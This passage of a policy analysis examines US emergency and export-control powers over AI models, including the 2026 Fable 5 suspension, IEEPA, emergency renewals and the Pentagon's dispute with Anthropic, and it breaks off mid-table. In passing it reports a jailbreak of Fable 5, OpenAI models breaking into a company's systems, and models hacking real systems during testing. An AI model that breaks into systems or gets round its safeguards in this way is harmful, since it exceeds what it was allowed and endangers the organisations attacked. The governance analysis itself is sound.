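In June 2026 officials decided so quickly that a trigger could hardly have saved any time, and a bounded power would not necessarily have slowed them down. If Lutnick had been acting under something like the food law, he could have given Anthropic a few hours to withdraw the models, ordered a stop the same evening and held a hearing by Sunday. The actual controls lasted 18 days without a hearing.

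### Where the comparison with AI breaks down

Drug and food recalls have to reach products in warehouses, pharmacies and people's kitchens, whereas a provider can switch off a hosted model remotely. Most of the response time for AI is therefore spent deciding, so a week of deliberation matters more than it would when shops need months to clear their shelves. A provider can also restore a model within hours, while a manufacturer that has lost a drug's approval may need to submit a new application. This strengthens the case for suspending a model first and reviewing the decision soon afterwards.

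Remote shutdown is also harder on users. Patients had pills at home and three months to find another treatment, while Fable 5's customers lost access in the middle of their work. An order could give hospitals a few days to switch, but this would be risky if the remaining users might include attackers. Open-weight models have the opposite problem, because a copy of the weights lasts as long as someone keeps it, whereas people eventually eat contaminated food or throw it away.

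Food recalls usually cover particular batches or one company's products, so shoppers can buy the same food from another batch or another maker. Users of an AI model all rely on the same weights, and a weakness in them may affect every product built on the model. Drug law has a closer parallel. When the Secretary suspends a drug as an imminent hazard, FDA must also suspend generic copies that rely on the original's approval for as long as the original is suspended, according to the eCFR, the government's online collection of regulations. An AI law could treat products built on a suspended model the same way, but officials would need the power to exempt some of them, because they may have safeguards that the original lacks.

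Health regulators also have settled ways to measure harm. A laboratory can test for salmonella, and FDA could use phenformin's death rate to estimate how many patients would die during the months that ordinary proceedings would take. Officials in June 2026 had no comparable figure for the harm another week of Fable 5 would cause. Harm from a drug usually builds up patient by patient, but an attacker might use a model for months without success and then do enormous damage in a day, so past incidents are a poor guide to how much harm a delay would allow.

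FDA also starts with more information, because a company must submit trial data to get a new drug approved. American developers need no such approval to release a model, so in an emergency officials may have only what the developer and a few testers have chosen to share. They could spend the first days collecting the kind of evidence that FDA already has on file.

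## Whether legal limits hold: export controls and emergency economic powers

The case for a bounded power assumes that officials will stay within a statute's limits, or that somebody will stop them when they do not. Two American laws contain such limits, with very mixed results. Lutnick used the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 (ECRA) to restrict Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 (IEEPA) lets presidents restrict transactions after declaring a national emergency over a foreign threat, and they have used it for almost fifty years.

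### The Export Control Reform Act

ECRA lets the Commerce Department control exports of dual-use items, which are civilian goods, software and technology that also have military uses. *The U.S. Export Control System and the Export Control Reform Act* (Fergusson and Kerr, 2021) lists it among several laws that restrict sensitive exports. Anyone who wilfully breaks ECRA's rules risks a fine of up to $1 million and up to 20 years in prison, which helps explain why Anthropic complied within hours.

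One of Lutnick's two legal grounds was ECRA's power over emerging technologies. Under the statute, as FindLaw reproduces it, the president first runs a process in which several departments identify technologies essential to national security. The departments must consider how far other countries have developed the technology and whether a control would stop it spreading, and they must let the public comment. Commerce then sets controls on those technologies. It can use interim controls, such as telling one company that it needs a licence.

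The first step already contains something close to the marginal-risk test that Maldonado wants, but officials seem to have skipped it. On a plain reading, Commerce can impose an interim control only on a technology that has been through the first step. The four House members who wrote to Lutnick in June asked whether the department had followed the required process (letter published by the Office of Rep. Liccardo). Kessler, the head of BIS, told Congress in July that there had been no interagency review and that none was required, according to S&P Global.

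Commerce had neglected this part of the law before. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Export Controls on Emerging and Foundational Technologies Still Not in Place* describes a congressional commission's complaint that the department had asked for public comments twice but had not carried out the 2018 mandate. Congress had told officials to identify dangerous technologies in advance but had set no deadline, much as the Delaney clause set none for Red No. 3.

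Lutnick also cited the risk of diversion to military intelligence in certain countries, including China and Russia, a ground that doesn't require that process. Mayer Brown thinks the public record gives this concern a factual basis, but calls it unprecedented to use the provision for a licence requirement covering every foreign person in the world. The first ground was broad enough for such a requirement but came with a procedure. By also citing the second, which concerned particular countries, Lutnick issued a broad order without that procedure.

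### One letter, one company

An is-informed letter avoids public rulemaking. Kessler told Congress that it also does not need the sign-off from the State, Defense and Energy departments that BIS seeks on licence applications. BIS can therefore forbid an export by letter with less review inside the government than a company's application to export would receive.

BIS has sometimes used these letters as a stopgap. In August 2022 it told Nvidia and AMD by letter that they needed licences to sell their most advanced AI chips to China. About six weeks later it published a rule for the whole industry. The letter lets officials act immediately, and the rule then defines the restriction for everyone else. No published rule followed the letter to Anthropic.

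The order reached foreign nationals in the United States through the deemed-export rule, which also creates compliance work for customers. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* warns that a company could break the rule if its foreign employees used a controlled model indirectly, for instance through an internal tool that passes their requests to the model.

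A company that thinks a letter is unjustified has little chance in court. The Administrative Procedure Act (APA) normally requires agencies to take public comments on new rules and lets judges overturn arbitrary agency decisions. U.S. Code's *Administrative procedure* (2024) exempts nearly everything BIS does under ECRA from both provisions, apart from certain penalty proceedings. The president must give two congressional committees advance notice of changes to the export regulations, with reasons, but this requirement does not cover a letter to one company because the letter does not change the regulations.

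Companies can still argue that an official violated the Constitution or went beyond what the statute allows. The second argument rarely succeeds when the APA does not apply, and in 2025 the Supreme Court compared it to a Hail Mary pass. A judge hearing such a case would consider whether ECRA lets Commerce control access to AI models at all, not whether the evidence about Fable 5 was sound.

### Whether remote use of a model is an export

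Fable 5's users sent it text and received text back, while the model stayed on servers that Anthropic controlled. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) distinguishes three things the government might be controlling.

| What counts as the export | Whom the control reaches | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| The weights | Foreign employees who handle them, and anyone who receives a copy | Ordinary users never receive the weights |
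| Dangerous outputs | Foreign users who get answers that help them build or use controlled items | It covers only some answers |
| Any access to the running model | Every foreign user | BIS has not traditionally treated remote use of software as an export |

The June order restricted all access, which is the hardest of the three to justify. BIS said in advisory opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that a customer's remote use of software is not an export as long as the provider does not transfer the technology or source code. Mayer Brown notes that the opinions are still on the BIS website and that companies have relied on them widely.

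The government's best argument rests on what a model can do. In *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension*, Loveless points out that export controls have always covered intangible technology, and that a frontier model is the kind of dual-use capability they exist for. If a foreign intelligence service can get working exploit code from a model, it hardly matters that the weights stayed in America. Officials could add that users can copy some of a model's abilities through distillation.

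Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds this a considerable stretch. To count as a deemed export, a release must reveal the technology, and BIS said in 2016 that theoretical or potential access is not enough. Giving a foreign national in the United States source code, which programmers can read, can be a deemed export, but giving them object code, the version a computer runs, is not. This is so even though a skilled person can sometimes recover source code from object code. If that possibility does not make sharing object code a deemed export, the possibility of distillation should not make sharing a chatbot's answers one.

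The argument based on the model's outputs is stronger, because users plainly receive them. The regulations define technology as information needed to develop, produce or use a controlled item, and instructions for a cyberweapon might qualify. But Lutnick's letter identified no such item. This theory would support a ban on certain answers, or on the whole model if Anthropic's filters could not stop those answers. The legal question would then depend on how serious the jailbreak was, which was the fact the two sides disputed most.

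Harvard Law Review also suggests that Anthropic could have invoked an exclusion for software that is already widely disseminated. This argument seems weaker, since Anthropic had given the public access to Fable 5 but not the software itself. The exclusion fits open-weight models much better, so officials have little power under export law over a model once its developer has published the weights.

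#### The rule on model weights

For a few months in 2025, the United States had a written, public rule on exporting AI models. The Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule, issued that January, put the weights of closed models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations on the export control list but left out published weights. Developers could check in advance whether a model exceeded the threshold.

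BIS announced in May 2025 that it was rescinding the rule, saying the rule had stifled American innovation. Mayer Brown describes the result as a policy of not enforcing the rule. Either way, BIS was applying no written standard for models when Amazon reported its jailbreak a year later. The old rule would not have settled the matter, because it controlled model weights but not remote use. Mayer Brown suggests that BIS could still use a temporary category on the control list to publish the technical features that worry it, so that all developers would know what might lead to a restriction.

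#### The Remote Access Security Act

Congress has been considering a bill that would explicitly give BIS power over remote use. The House passed it 369 to 22 in January 2026 (Crowell & Moring, *House Passes Remote Access Security Act*, 2026), and PolicySoup's *Remote Access Security Act* lists it as in the Senate Banking Committee. The senators behind a companion bill wrote that ECRA "does not explicitly address remote access" (Office of Sen. McCormick, *Senators McCormick and Wyden Introduces Remote Access Security Act*, 2025).

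Critics of the June order treat the bill as evidence that BIS lacked the power. The bill supports their view only to a limited extent, because Congress sometimes passes laws to remove doubt about a power an agency already has, and courts give little weight to a later Congress's view of what an earlier one meant.

The U.S. House of Representatives' *Remote Access Security Act* would settle the doubt in the government's favour while adding few limits. It covers a foreign person's use, over a network, of a controlled item in another location, if the Secretary determines that the use could pose a "serious risk" to national security or foreign policy. A Canadian in Chicago using a model on a server in Virginia would apparently be covered. The Secretary must keep congressional committees informed about planned regulations, but the bill does not mention letters. The new power would be part of ECRA,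 so it would also share that law's exemption from ordinary court review.

### Nvidia's H20 chip

Nvidia designed the H20, a less powerful AI chip, to comply with American limits on sales to China. On April 9, 2025, the government told Nvidia it now needed a licence to sell the chip there, because a Chinese supercomputer might use it. Five days later, officials said the requirement would last indefinitely. Nvidia took a charge of $4.5 billion, mostly for chips it could no longer sell and supplies it had agreed to buy.

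In July the government reversed itself and told Nvidia it would grant the licences. Lutnick linked the decision to trade talks in which the United States wanted rare-earth magnets from China. In August Nvidia and AMD agreed to give the government 15% of their revenue from the Chinese sales in return for licences. Trump said he had first asked for 20%. Nvidia reported later that month that the government had not published a regulation on the arrangement.

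Some officials argued that selling the H20 would keep Chinese developers dependent on American technology, and that Huawei's chips were catching up anyway. If they were right, the April restriction may have been a mistake and the July decision a correction. But giving the Treasury 15% of the revenue does nothing to keep the chips out of a military supercomputer, and if the sales posed no danger, Nvidia should not have needed to pay.

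In late May 2025 BIS also sent letters restricting sales of chip-design software to China, then withdrew them about six weeks later as part of a trade agreement. In December Trump said he would allow sales of the H200, a much more capable chip, in return for a 25% share.

The Constitution forbids taxes on exports, and ECRA forbids fees for licence applications. These limits should have prevented the revenue share, but neither did, because nobody had both a reason to sue and an obvious right to do so. Nvidia had little reason to sue because it preferred keeping 85% of its Chinese revenue to losing all of it, and a member of the public would have struggled to show a judge that the arrangement had harmed them personally.

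The same could happen with AI models. An official who can restrict a model indefinitely and lift the restriction on any terms can ask for things unrelated to the danger, such as the computing power that Anthropic promised in June. A company losing money every day has more reason to agree than to challenge the demand in court. Kessler made this leverage fairly explicit in July when he said companies now know that BIS has "tools at our disposal" if they stay out of the voluntary review process.

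### IEEPA and the National Emergencies Act

If a court had ruled that remote access is not an export, the president could have tried the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) instead. As the U.S. Supreme Court explained in *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump* (2026), the president must identify an "unusual and extraordinary threat" that comes wholly or largely from abroad, and declare a national emergency. The president may then block, regulate or prohibit transactions involving property in which a foreign country or national has an interest.

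These conditions exclude some AI emergencies. If an American model escaped its developer's control and attacked American hospitals, the threat would not obviously come from abroad. An order under IEEPA could stop Anthropic from selling Fable 5 to foreign customers, but it would be hard to use one to block a sale to an American company with no foreign owners. The power fits foreign misuse of a hosted model quite well, though. Sanctions on Russia already cover some cloud services, as noted in the Harvard Law Review.

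Having to declare an emergency restrains presidents very little. The National Emergencies Act of 1976 does not define an emergency. The Preamble's *Forty-Eight Emergencies and Counting* explains that under the Act a president must give public notice of an emergency, the emergency lapses after a year by default, and Congress has a procedure for ending it.

#### The lost veto

Congress originally kept the power to end an emergency by a majority vote of both houses, without the president's signature. But in *INS v. Chadha* (1983), a deportation case, the Supreme Court ruled that Congress can overturn executive decisions only by passing a law, which the president can veto. Diamond (2026), in *One Emergency After Another*, describes the two-thirds majority needed to override a veto as effectively insurmountable.

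In 2019, both houses of Congress voted to end the emergency that President Trump had declared to pay for a border wall. Trump vetoed the resolution, and Congress failed to override the veto. Congress tried again that autumn with the same result. Congress did end the Covid emergency in 2023, but President Biden signed that resolution.

The check had depended on majorities in Congress being able to overrule the president. After *Chadha*, a president can keep an emergency going with the support of slightly more than a third of one house. An AI law that let Congress cancel a restriction by a simple resolution would have the same constitutional defect.

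#### Yearly renewal

A national emergency still expires after one year unless the president renews it. The Brennan Center's *Declared National Emergencies Under the National Emergencies Act* (2026) shows at least 45 emergencies in force in late June 2026. The oldest dates from November 1979, when Iranian students were holding American diplomats hostage in Tehran. The hostages came home in January 1981, but the president last renewed the emergency in November 2025.

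The law that preceded ECRA lapsed several times, and presidents kept its regulations in force by declaring emergencies under IEEPA. The latest of these emergencies began in August 2001. ECRA gave most of the controls a permanent legal basis in 2018, but the president renewed the emergency again in August 2025.

The expiry date ends emergencies that presidents no longer want. Nobody seems to have renewed the one President Obama declared over swine flu in 2009, for example. An emergency can also lapse because officials are careless. The Brennan Center records that one of the Iran emergencies technically lapsed for two months in 2018 because the renewal notice came too late. But the date almost never ends an emergency that the president wants to keep, because the president can renew it by issuing a short notice.

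Part of this record is less alarming than the total suggests, because many of the emergencies support sanctions on particular governments or armed groups, and a threat such as North Korea's can last longer than a year. The Congressional Research Service's *The International Emergency Economic Powers Act* counted 69 IEEPA emergencies declared by January 2024, of which 39 were ongoing and 30 had been ended by presidents or allowed to lapse. Still, when presidents use an emergency law for decades of ordinary foreign policy, Congress never has to decide whether it agrees.

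Presidents are also declaring emergencies more often. From 1981 to early 2025 they declared about seven per four-year term, and Trump declared that many in the first month of his second term, according to The Spokesman-Review. Diamond doubts that all of these are genuine. He cites the energy emergency of January 2025, in which the president declared an energy shortage while his administration was trying to stop wind farm construction. Courts often decline to examine such declarations, treating them as political questions.

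A president who wanted to restrict an AI model might not need to declare a new emergency, because so many are already in force. A 2015 emergency covers malicious cyber activity, and a 2019 emergency covers foreign threats to communications technology. The president renewed both in the spring of 2026. According to the Harvard Law Review, the 2019 emergency probably doesn't fit, since it concerns technology coming into the country.

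Congress could change this, because American presidents get their emergency powers mainly from statutes and not from the Constitution, as Goitein (2025) emphasises in *The Dangers and Limits of Government by Emergency Rule*. But a president can veto a bill that reduces those powers, and Diamond expects Trump to do so.

### TikTok, WeChat and informational materials

IEEPA has a narrower limit that has worked better. It bars the president from regulating or prohibiting, even indirectly, the import or export of "informational materials" such as books, films and news. Congress added this exception in 1988 and broadened it in 1994. A separate exception protects personal communications.

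In August 2020 Trump issued orders against TikTok, the video app, and WeChat, a messaging app used by many Chinese-speaking Americans. Both have Chinese owners, and he relied on the 2019 emergency. Judges blocked the main restrictions in both cases before they took effect:

- In September a judge in San Francisco blocked the WeChat ban on free-speech grounds, after users argued that they had no real substitute for the app. She thought there was little evidence that banning it for everyone would address the government's security concerns.
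- Later that month a judge in Washington blocked the ban on new TikTok downloads, because it would indirectly restrict informational materials and personal communications. He blocked the remaining restrictions in December.
- In October a judge in Philadelphia also blocked the wider TikTok restrictions, in a case brought by people who made videos for the app.

President Biden revoked both orders in June 2021. In 2024 Congress passed a law requiring TikTok's Chinese owner to sell the app or see it banned in the United States, and the Supreme Court upheld it in January 2025. Trump then told the Justice Department not to enforce the law, and repeatedly extended that instruction while he arranged a sale. The courts had earlier stopped him from using a power he did not have, but nobody made him enforce this law. Mandatory triggers could fail in the same way, because they also depend on an executive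 willing to carry them out.

These cases would help someone challenging an order against an AI model, though not decisively. According to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026), Legion LegalTech, the customer that sued over Fable 5, argued that the order exceeded both ECRA and IEEPA and that Fable 5 and its outputs were informational materials. Harvard Law Review describes IEEPA's exception for informational materials as a limit that the export regulations lack. But ECRA's section on emerging technologies bars Commerce from using that section to control technology that falls within IEEPA's exceptions. The limit therefore applies to one of Lutnick's two grounds and probably not to the other.

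It is also unclear whether the exception covers a chatbot's answers. The Treasury Department, which runs most IEEPA sanctions, reads it as covering only material that already exists, and a model writes its answer after the user asks. A lawyer for the users could reply that a TikTok ban would have mostly blocked videos that people had not yet made. A judge might still be less willing to protect exploit code than home videos.

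Timing may matter more than either argument. The 2020 orders gave the companies 45 days before the restrictions took effect, so users could sue before they lost access. The June 2026 order took effect immediately. Legion sued 11 days later and dropped the case after access returned, as Spencer Fane describes, so no court ruled on whether the order was lawful.

### *Learning Resources v. Trump*

In 2025 Trump used IEEPA to impose tariffs on imports from nearly every country, citing drug trafficking and trade deficits. On February 20, 2026, the Supreme Court ruled 6–3 that the law does not allow tariffs. IEEPA gives the president nine powers over foreign transactions, including the powers to "regulate" and "prohibit" them, but not the power to tax. The majority noted that whenever Congress has let presidents set tariffs, it has said so clearly and attached limits.

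The ruling does not protect AI companies from being cut off from foreign customers. The majority contrasted tariffs with blocking imports and prohibiting transactions, both of which IEEPA authorises, so an order forbidding a company to serve foreigners would be much easier to defend in court than a tariff. Making the company pay for permission to serve them would be harder to defend than forbidding it. The Court also repeated that the Constitution forbids taxing exports, which makes the H20 arrangement look even more doubtful.

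Lawyers for an AI company would also quote a broader part of Chief Justice Roberts's opinion. He wrote that a president who claims an extraordinary power must show that Congress clearly granted it, even in an emergency. They could argue that Congress never clearly made answering a prompt an "export". But only two other justices joined that part. Three more reached the same result through ordinary statutory interpretation, and the three dissenters would have upheld the tariffs. This argument is also weaker because suspending two models is a much smaller matter than taxing most of the country's imports.

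The case shows how slow the courts can be. Lower courts ruled against the tariffs in 2025 but put their decisions on hold, so the government kept collecting them until the Supreme Court ruled (Congressional Research Service (2026)). By then the government had collected more than $130 billion, according to Leadership Now Project's *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump*. The administration imposed replacement tariffs under another law within hours of the Supreme Court's ruling.

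Even with that substitution, the ruling limited the administration's power to impose tariffs. The replacement law caps tariffs at 15% and limits them to 150 days unless Congress extends them, whereas the government had claimed that IEEPA allowed any rate for any length of time.

### Ackerman's escalating majorities

In *The Emergency Constitution* (2004), an essay about detaining suspects after terrorist attacks, Yale constitutional lawyer Bruce Ackerman proposed a way to stop emergencies from renewing automatically. The executive could act alone for a week or two. The emergency would then end unless a majority of the legislature voted to continue it for two months. Extending it for another two months would require 60% of the votes, the two months after that 70%, and every later renewal 80%.

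If the first stage lasted two weeks, the June 12 order would have lapsed on June 26 unless Congress voted to extend it. A majority vote could have extended it until late August. By late December, the government would have needed the support of four-fifths of legislators to keep it in force.

Since *Chadha*, an emergency under the National Emergencies Act continues unless opponents can assemble a two-thirds majority. Ackerman's plan would reverse this by ending an emergency unless supporters can assemble a majority, with the required majority rising over time. He reasoned that a large minority would always tolerate a real emergency but would eventually refuse to go along with a false one.

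David Cole, another law professor, doubted that legislators would protect people whom the public fears, and trusted courts more. An AI company is better placed than a terrorism suspect to win legislators' support, since it has lobbyists and customers in every state. This creates the opposite risk, that a company could persuade a minority of legislators (21 senators, once renewal requires an 80% vote) to let a justified restriction lapse and a dangerous model go back online.

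The plan also assumes that emergencies fade. Fear of another terrorist attack declines over time, but a model that can help someone build a pathogen is as dangerous after eight months as on the first day. Ackerman could answer that a lasting danger calls for an ordinary law, which needs only a majority and the president's signature. That is reasonable if Congress can pass one in six months, but by December 2026 it had not passed a law on dangerous models, after several years of warnings.

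One Congress also cannot stop a later one from changing a statute by an ordinary majority, so a requirement of 60% or 80% would last only as long as legislators wanted to keep it. A simpler proposal, the ARTICLE ONE Act, avoids this problem. Introduced by Senator Mike Lee of Utah in 2019, it would have ended most emergencies after 30 days unless both houses approved them. But it exempted emergencies that relied only on IEEPA, so most existing emergencies would have been unaffected.

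South Africa has tried something similar to Ackerman's plan. Its constitution limits a state of emergency to 21 days unless the National Assembly extends it, and every extension after the first needs 60% of the votes. When Covid arrived in 2020, the government instead declared a "state of disaster" under an ordinary statute, which let a minister extend it one month at a time, and kept it in place for about two years. The constitutional limits may have discouraged the government from using its harshest powers, but they did not limit how long it governed by emergency rules.

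### The limits that worked

Legal limits have held best when the grant of power was narrow. In the tariff and TikTok cases, judges could compare what the president had done with a list of permitted actions or an exception, without deciding whether China was a threat or whether trade deficits were an emergency. Courts make that kind of comparison well, even when the subject is national security. But narrow wording works only if somebody can enforce it. ECRA's limits on emerging technologies are fairly specific, yet they did not visibly slow Lutnick down, because the law blocks the usual route to court and the one lawsuit ended before a ruling.

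Courts have been slow, but they have sometimes questioned security claims. Diamond reports that five courts blocked the administration's attempt to halt offshore wind projects despite its national security arguments. An AI law could allow the same scrutiny by leaving out ECRA's exemption, and could address the delay by requiring judges to rule within days.

Requiring officials to renew their own emergency powers has failed to limit those powers for almost fifty years. The FRONTIER Act would also let the Secretary who issued an order renew it, although it goes further than the National Emergencies Act by requiring new findings and providing for court review. But if no company sues, perhaps because the affected company is negotiating to get its model back, the Secretary could keep renewing the order much as presidents have renewed the Iran emergency. Requiring a judge to approve each renewal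 would give the decision to someone other than the Secretary, even if no company sued.

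## Political retaliation

An official who can switch off a company's product can use that power to punish the company for disagreeing with the government. In August 2026 a federal judge ruled that the Trump administration had punished Anthropic for its speech when the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk. The designation kept Anthropic's Claude models out of military work but left the public free to use them. It was not an emergency restriction, but judges have examined the motives behind it far more closely than those behind the Fable 5 order.

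### The Pentagon's quarrel with Anthropic

American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, according to Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026). Anthropic's terms prohibited using it for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. In the autumn of 2025 the Pentagon asked the company to allow "all lawful uses" instead. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two, arguing that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous weapons and that existing law did not anticipate what AI could do for surveillance. The Pentagon did not want a supplier deciding which lawful operations it could carry out.

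Both sides took the argument to the press. On February 24, 2026, Pete Hegseth, who heads the Pentagon, gave Anthropic three days to accept his terms. If it refused, he said, he would either designate it a supply-chain risk or use the Defense Production Act to force it to supply Claude without the restrictions. Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, publicly refused on February 26.

The next afternoon President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. He called it a "RADICAL LEFT, WOKE COMPANY" and threatened "major civil and criminal consequences" if it did not help agencies switch to other suppliers. About an hour later Hegseth accused Anthropic of "arrogance" and "corporate virtue-signaling". He ordered the designation and told military contractors to stop all business with the company, including business unrelated to the military.

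Hegseth signed the formal designation on March 3 under two procurement laws that Lawfare describes as rarely used. One dates from 2010 and covers sensitive military systems. Under the other, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, legal challenges go directly to the D.C. Circuit, so Anthropic filed two cases on March 9, one there and one in San Francisco.

### How two courts reached different results

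Lin ruled first, issuing a preliminary injunction on March 26 that temporarily blocked Trump's ban, Hegseth's instruction to contractors and the designation under the 2010 law. Charlie Bullock of LawAI told Breaking Defense that lawyers disagreed about whether the injunction also covered the designation under the 2018 law.

On April 8 the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend that second designation while it considered the case. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the judges weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm" to one company against interfering with the military's choice of AI during a war. MeriTalk reported that after the two rulings Anthropic could not get Pentagon contracts but could keep working with other agencies. Defence contractors could use Claude outside their Pentagon work.

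In her final ruling on August 27, Lin found that the government had retaliated against Anthropic for its speech, denied it a fair hearing and broken the 2010 law. On September 25, a D.C. Circuit panel voted two to one to uphold the exclusion under the 2018 law (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label*, 2026).

| | Lin, San Francisco | Panel majority, D.C. Circuit |
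|---|---|---|
| Law | The 2010 law, plus the Constitution | The 2018 law, plus the Constitution |
| Actions under review | The government-wide ban, the ban on contractors' dealings and the designation | The Pentagon's exclusion of Claude from its own supply chain |
| Whose sabotage counts as a risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| View of the evidence | Slim, and a pretext for punishment | "Ample support" for the Pentagon's conclusion |
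| Result | Unlawful | Lawful |

The difference in wording between the two laws probably matters. Lin held that a company does not become an adversary by openly insisting on contract terms, because the 2010 law is aimed at covert sabotage. The 2018 law does not use the word "adversary". In its request for a rehearing, Anthropic complains that the majority would let officials exclude contractors "absent any evidence of hostility or bad motive", according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026).

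Lin was also judging much broader measures. The government admitted that no statute allowed Hegseth to bar contractors from all business with Anthropic, and Trump's ban covered agencies with no national security role. A military's decision to remove software it distrusts from its own systems is easier to defend.

The courts differed most in how far they trusted the government's account. The Pentagon's whole explanation was a four-page memo dated one business day after Hegseth announced the decision. The Pentagon mainly feared that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during an operation. After Anthropic showed that it could not reach models the Pentagon had already deployed, the government stopped defending that claim and argued instead that Anthropic might poison a future version. Lin treated the change as evidence of pretext. She also pointed to an email from the day after the designation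 in which a Pentagon official told Amodei that they were "very close" to a deal.

At the D.C. Circuit's hearing in May, Judges Gregory Katsas and Neomi Rao, both Trump appointees, questioned whether a court could second-guess Hegseth at all, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026). They later formed the majority, and Judge Karen Henderson, a George H. W. Bush appointee, dissented, so the split did not simply follow party lines.

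The majority's position is strongest on the Pentagon's freedom to choose its suppliers. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, argues that Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty a military faces when a critical supplier reserves control over lawful uses. But Lin's order lets the Pentagon stop buying Claude whenever it likes. In Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026), Anthropic's lawyer argues that officials who distrusted the model could have stopped doing business with the company. The government's lawyer replied that the Pentagon had to act quickly, which is hard to reconcile with a plan to keep using Claude for up to six months.

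### The position in December 2026

Lin did not put her August ruling on hold, although reports conflict on this. The confusion probably comes from her March injunction, which Lin (2026) delayed for seven days. In August the government asked for another seven-day delay, and Lin refused because the government had already obeyed the injunction for five months without identifying any harm. It is less clear whether the Ninth Circuit, which hears appeals from San Francisco, has since paused the ruling.

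The Pentagon can still exclude Claude under the 2018 law because the D.C. Circuit's decision stands for now. Anthropic asked the full court on October 13 to rehear the case, and by mid-November the court had not answered. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to grant the request because it has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018.

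### What a company must prove

The basic test comes from *Mt. Healthy City School District v. Doyle* (1977). Fred Doyle, a teacher without tenure, told a radio station about his school's new dress code for teachers. The school board declined to rehire him, citing the call and obscene gestures he had made at pupils. The Supreme Court held that an employee must first show that protected speech was a substantial or motivating factor in the decision. The employer can still win by proving that it would have made the same decision without the speech. The Court reasoned that without this defence, a bad teacher could protect his job by criticising the school.

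The same two steps apply to a company that accuses the government of retaliation. The company must also show that the punishment would discourage an ordinary person from speaking. The government then has to prove that it would have acted anyway, not just that it could have.

*National Rifle Association v. Vullo* (2024) concerned pressure on a critic's business partners. The NRA alleged that Maria Vullo, New York's financial regulator, had offered insurers leniency for violations if they stopped working with the gun lobby. The Supreme Court ruled unanimously that this, if true, violated the First Amendment, even though Vullo had authority over the insurers and some of the NRA's insurance programmes were illegal. Lin relied on the case to reject the Pentagon's claim that a dispute about contract terms involved no speech. The ruling would also help an AI company whose cloud provider or customers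 dropped it under official pressure.

National security claims make both steps harder. The best evidence of motive may be classified, and judges hesitate to call a security official's fear insincere. At the second step, the government needs only one convincing reason for acting, and with a powerful AI model it will usually have one. Lin distinguished a 2026 case in which the Ninth Circuit had sided with the government over an executive order. The accompanying talking points contained hostile remarks, but the order itself did not, and the Ninth Circuit accepted that the president had security reasons for it.

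Anthropic won in San Francisco largely because Trump and Hegseth had expressed their anger publicly. The government's memo blamed the company's "increasingly hostile manner through the press". Judge Lin asked the government's lawyer whether ending a contract solely to stop criticism of the president would be unconstitutional, and the lawyer would not give a yes or no answer. A more careful official would have written a memo only about software risks, which would have left Anthropic with much less evidence of retaliation.

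### Whether the Fable 5 order was retaliation

The June 12 order came while Anthropic was fighting the administration in both courts, less than four weeks after the hearing in Washington. Lin later found that the same administration had used a security power to make an example of the company. In June, too, officials published little evidence, and the order was broader than the dangers they described.

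Officials also treated OpenAI more gently than Anthropic. Anthropic's tests found that GPT-5.5 could identify the same flaws as Fable 5, but OpenAI received no export order. When officials worried about GPT-5.6, they asked OpenAI to limit its release. In July, OpenAI's models broke into a real company's systems, which is more harm than anyone has publicly traced to the Fable 5 jailbreak, and again no public export order followed.

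Several facts weaken these comparisons as evidence of retaliation. Officials thought Mythos was ahead of other models, and several companies had warned them about Fable 5 in particular. OpenAI agreed to the request about GPT-5.6, but officials say Amodei would not commit to withdrawing Fable 5. OpenAI itself switched off the prototype after the July break-in. Anthropic has also said its own models hacked real systems during testing, and no public export order followed that either.

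Other evidence suggests that the restrictions were not retaliation. The warning came from Amazon, which had invested heavily in Anthropic and had no obvious reason to want it punished for its politics. The administration had been working with the company on Mythos since April, and the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California describes the White House talks that month as "productive and constructive". The suspicion of Chinese access gave officials a separate reason to act. They also lifted the controls after 18 days, whereas Hegseth had called his decision final. Nothing public from June resembles his attack on the company's ideology.

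Retaliation is a reasonable suspicion, but the public evidence fits a rushed response to a real worry at least as well. Both could be true, since officials who disliked Anthropic may have been quicker to issue an order and less willing to hear its objections. Under *Mt. Healthy*, the company would still lose if the government showed that it would have issued the order anyway, and the National Security Agency's unpublished assessment might be enough.

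Retaliation is one of the few claims Anthropic could have brought, because export law blocks ordinary court review but not constitutional claims. Relief would probably have come too late, though. Lin took 17 days to grant the March injunction and delayed its effect for seven more. On the same timetable, a suit filed on June 12 would have brought relief on July 6, five days after Fable 5 returned.

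### When a fixed rule beats a biased official

A simple calculation shows how much bias it takes to cancel out an official's better information. All the numbers below are invented. Suppose that an attack using a certain model would do $1 billion of damage, and that shutting the model down would prevent the attack but cost users $100 million. Shutting it down is justified when the probability of the attack times the damage exceeds the cost of the shutdown:

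probability × $1 billion > $100 million

The probability must therefore be above 10%. Suppose five alarms come in, all about models made by a company that criticises the government. Two of the models are dangerous. The official knows the true probability each time, but the fixed rule depends on a test that misses one of the dangerous models.

The official also gains from hurting the critic. A bias of $30 million means that the official values hurting the critic as much as preventing $30 million of damage, and so orders a shutdown whenever the expected damage exceeds $70 million, rather than $100 million.

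| Probability of attack | Expected damage | Best decision | Fixed rule | Official with $30 million bias | Official with $50 million bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
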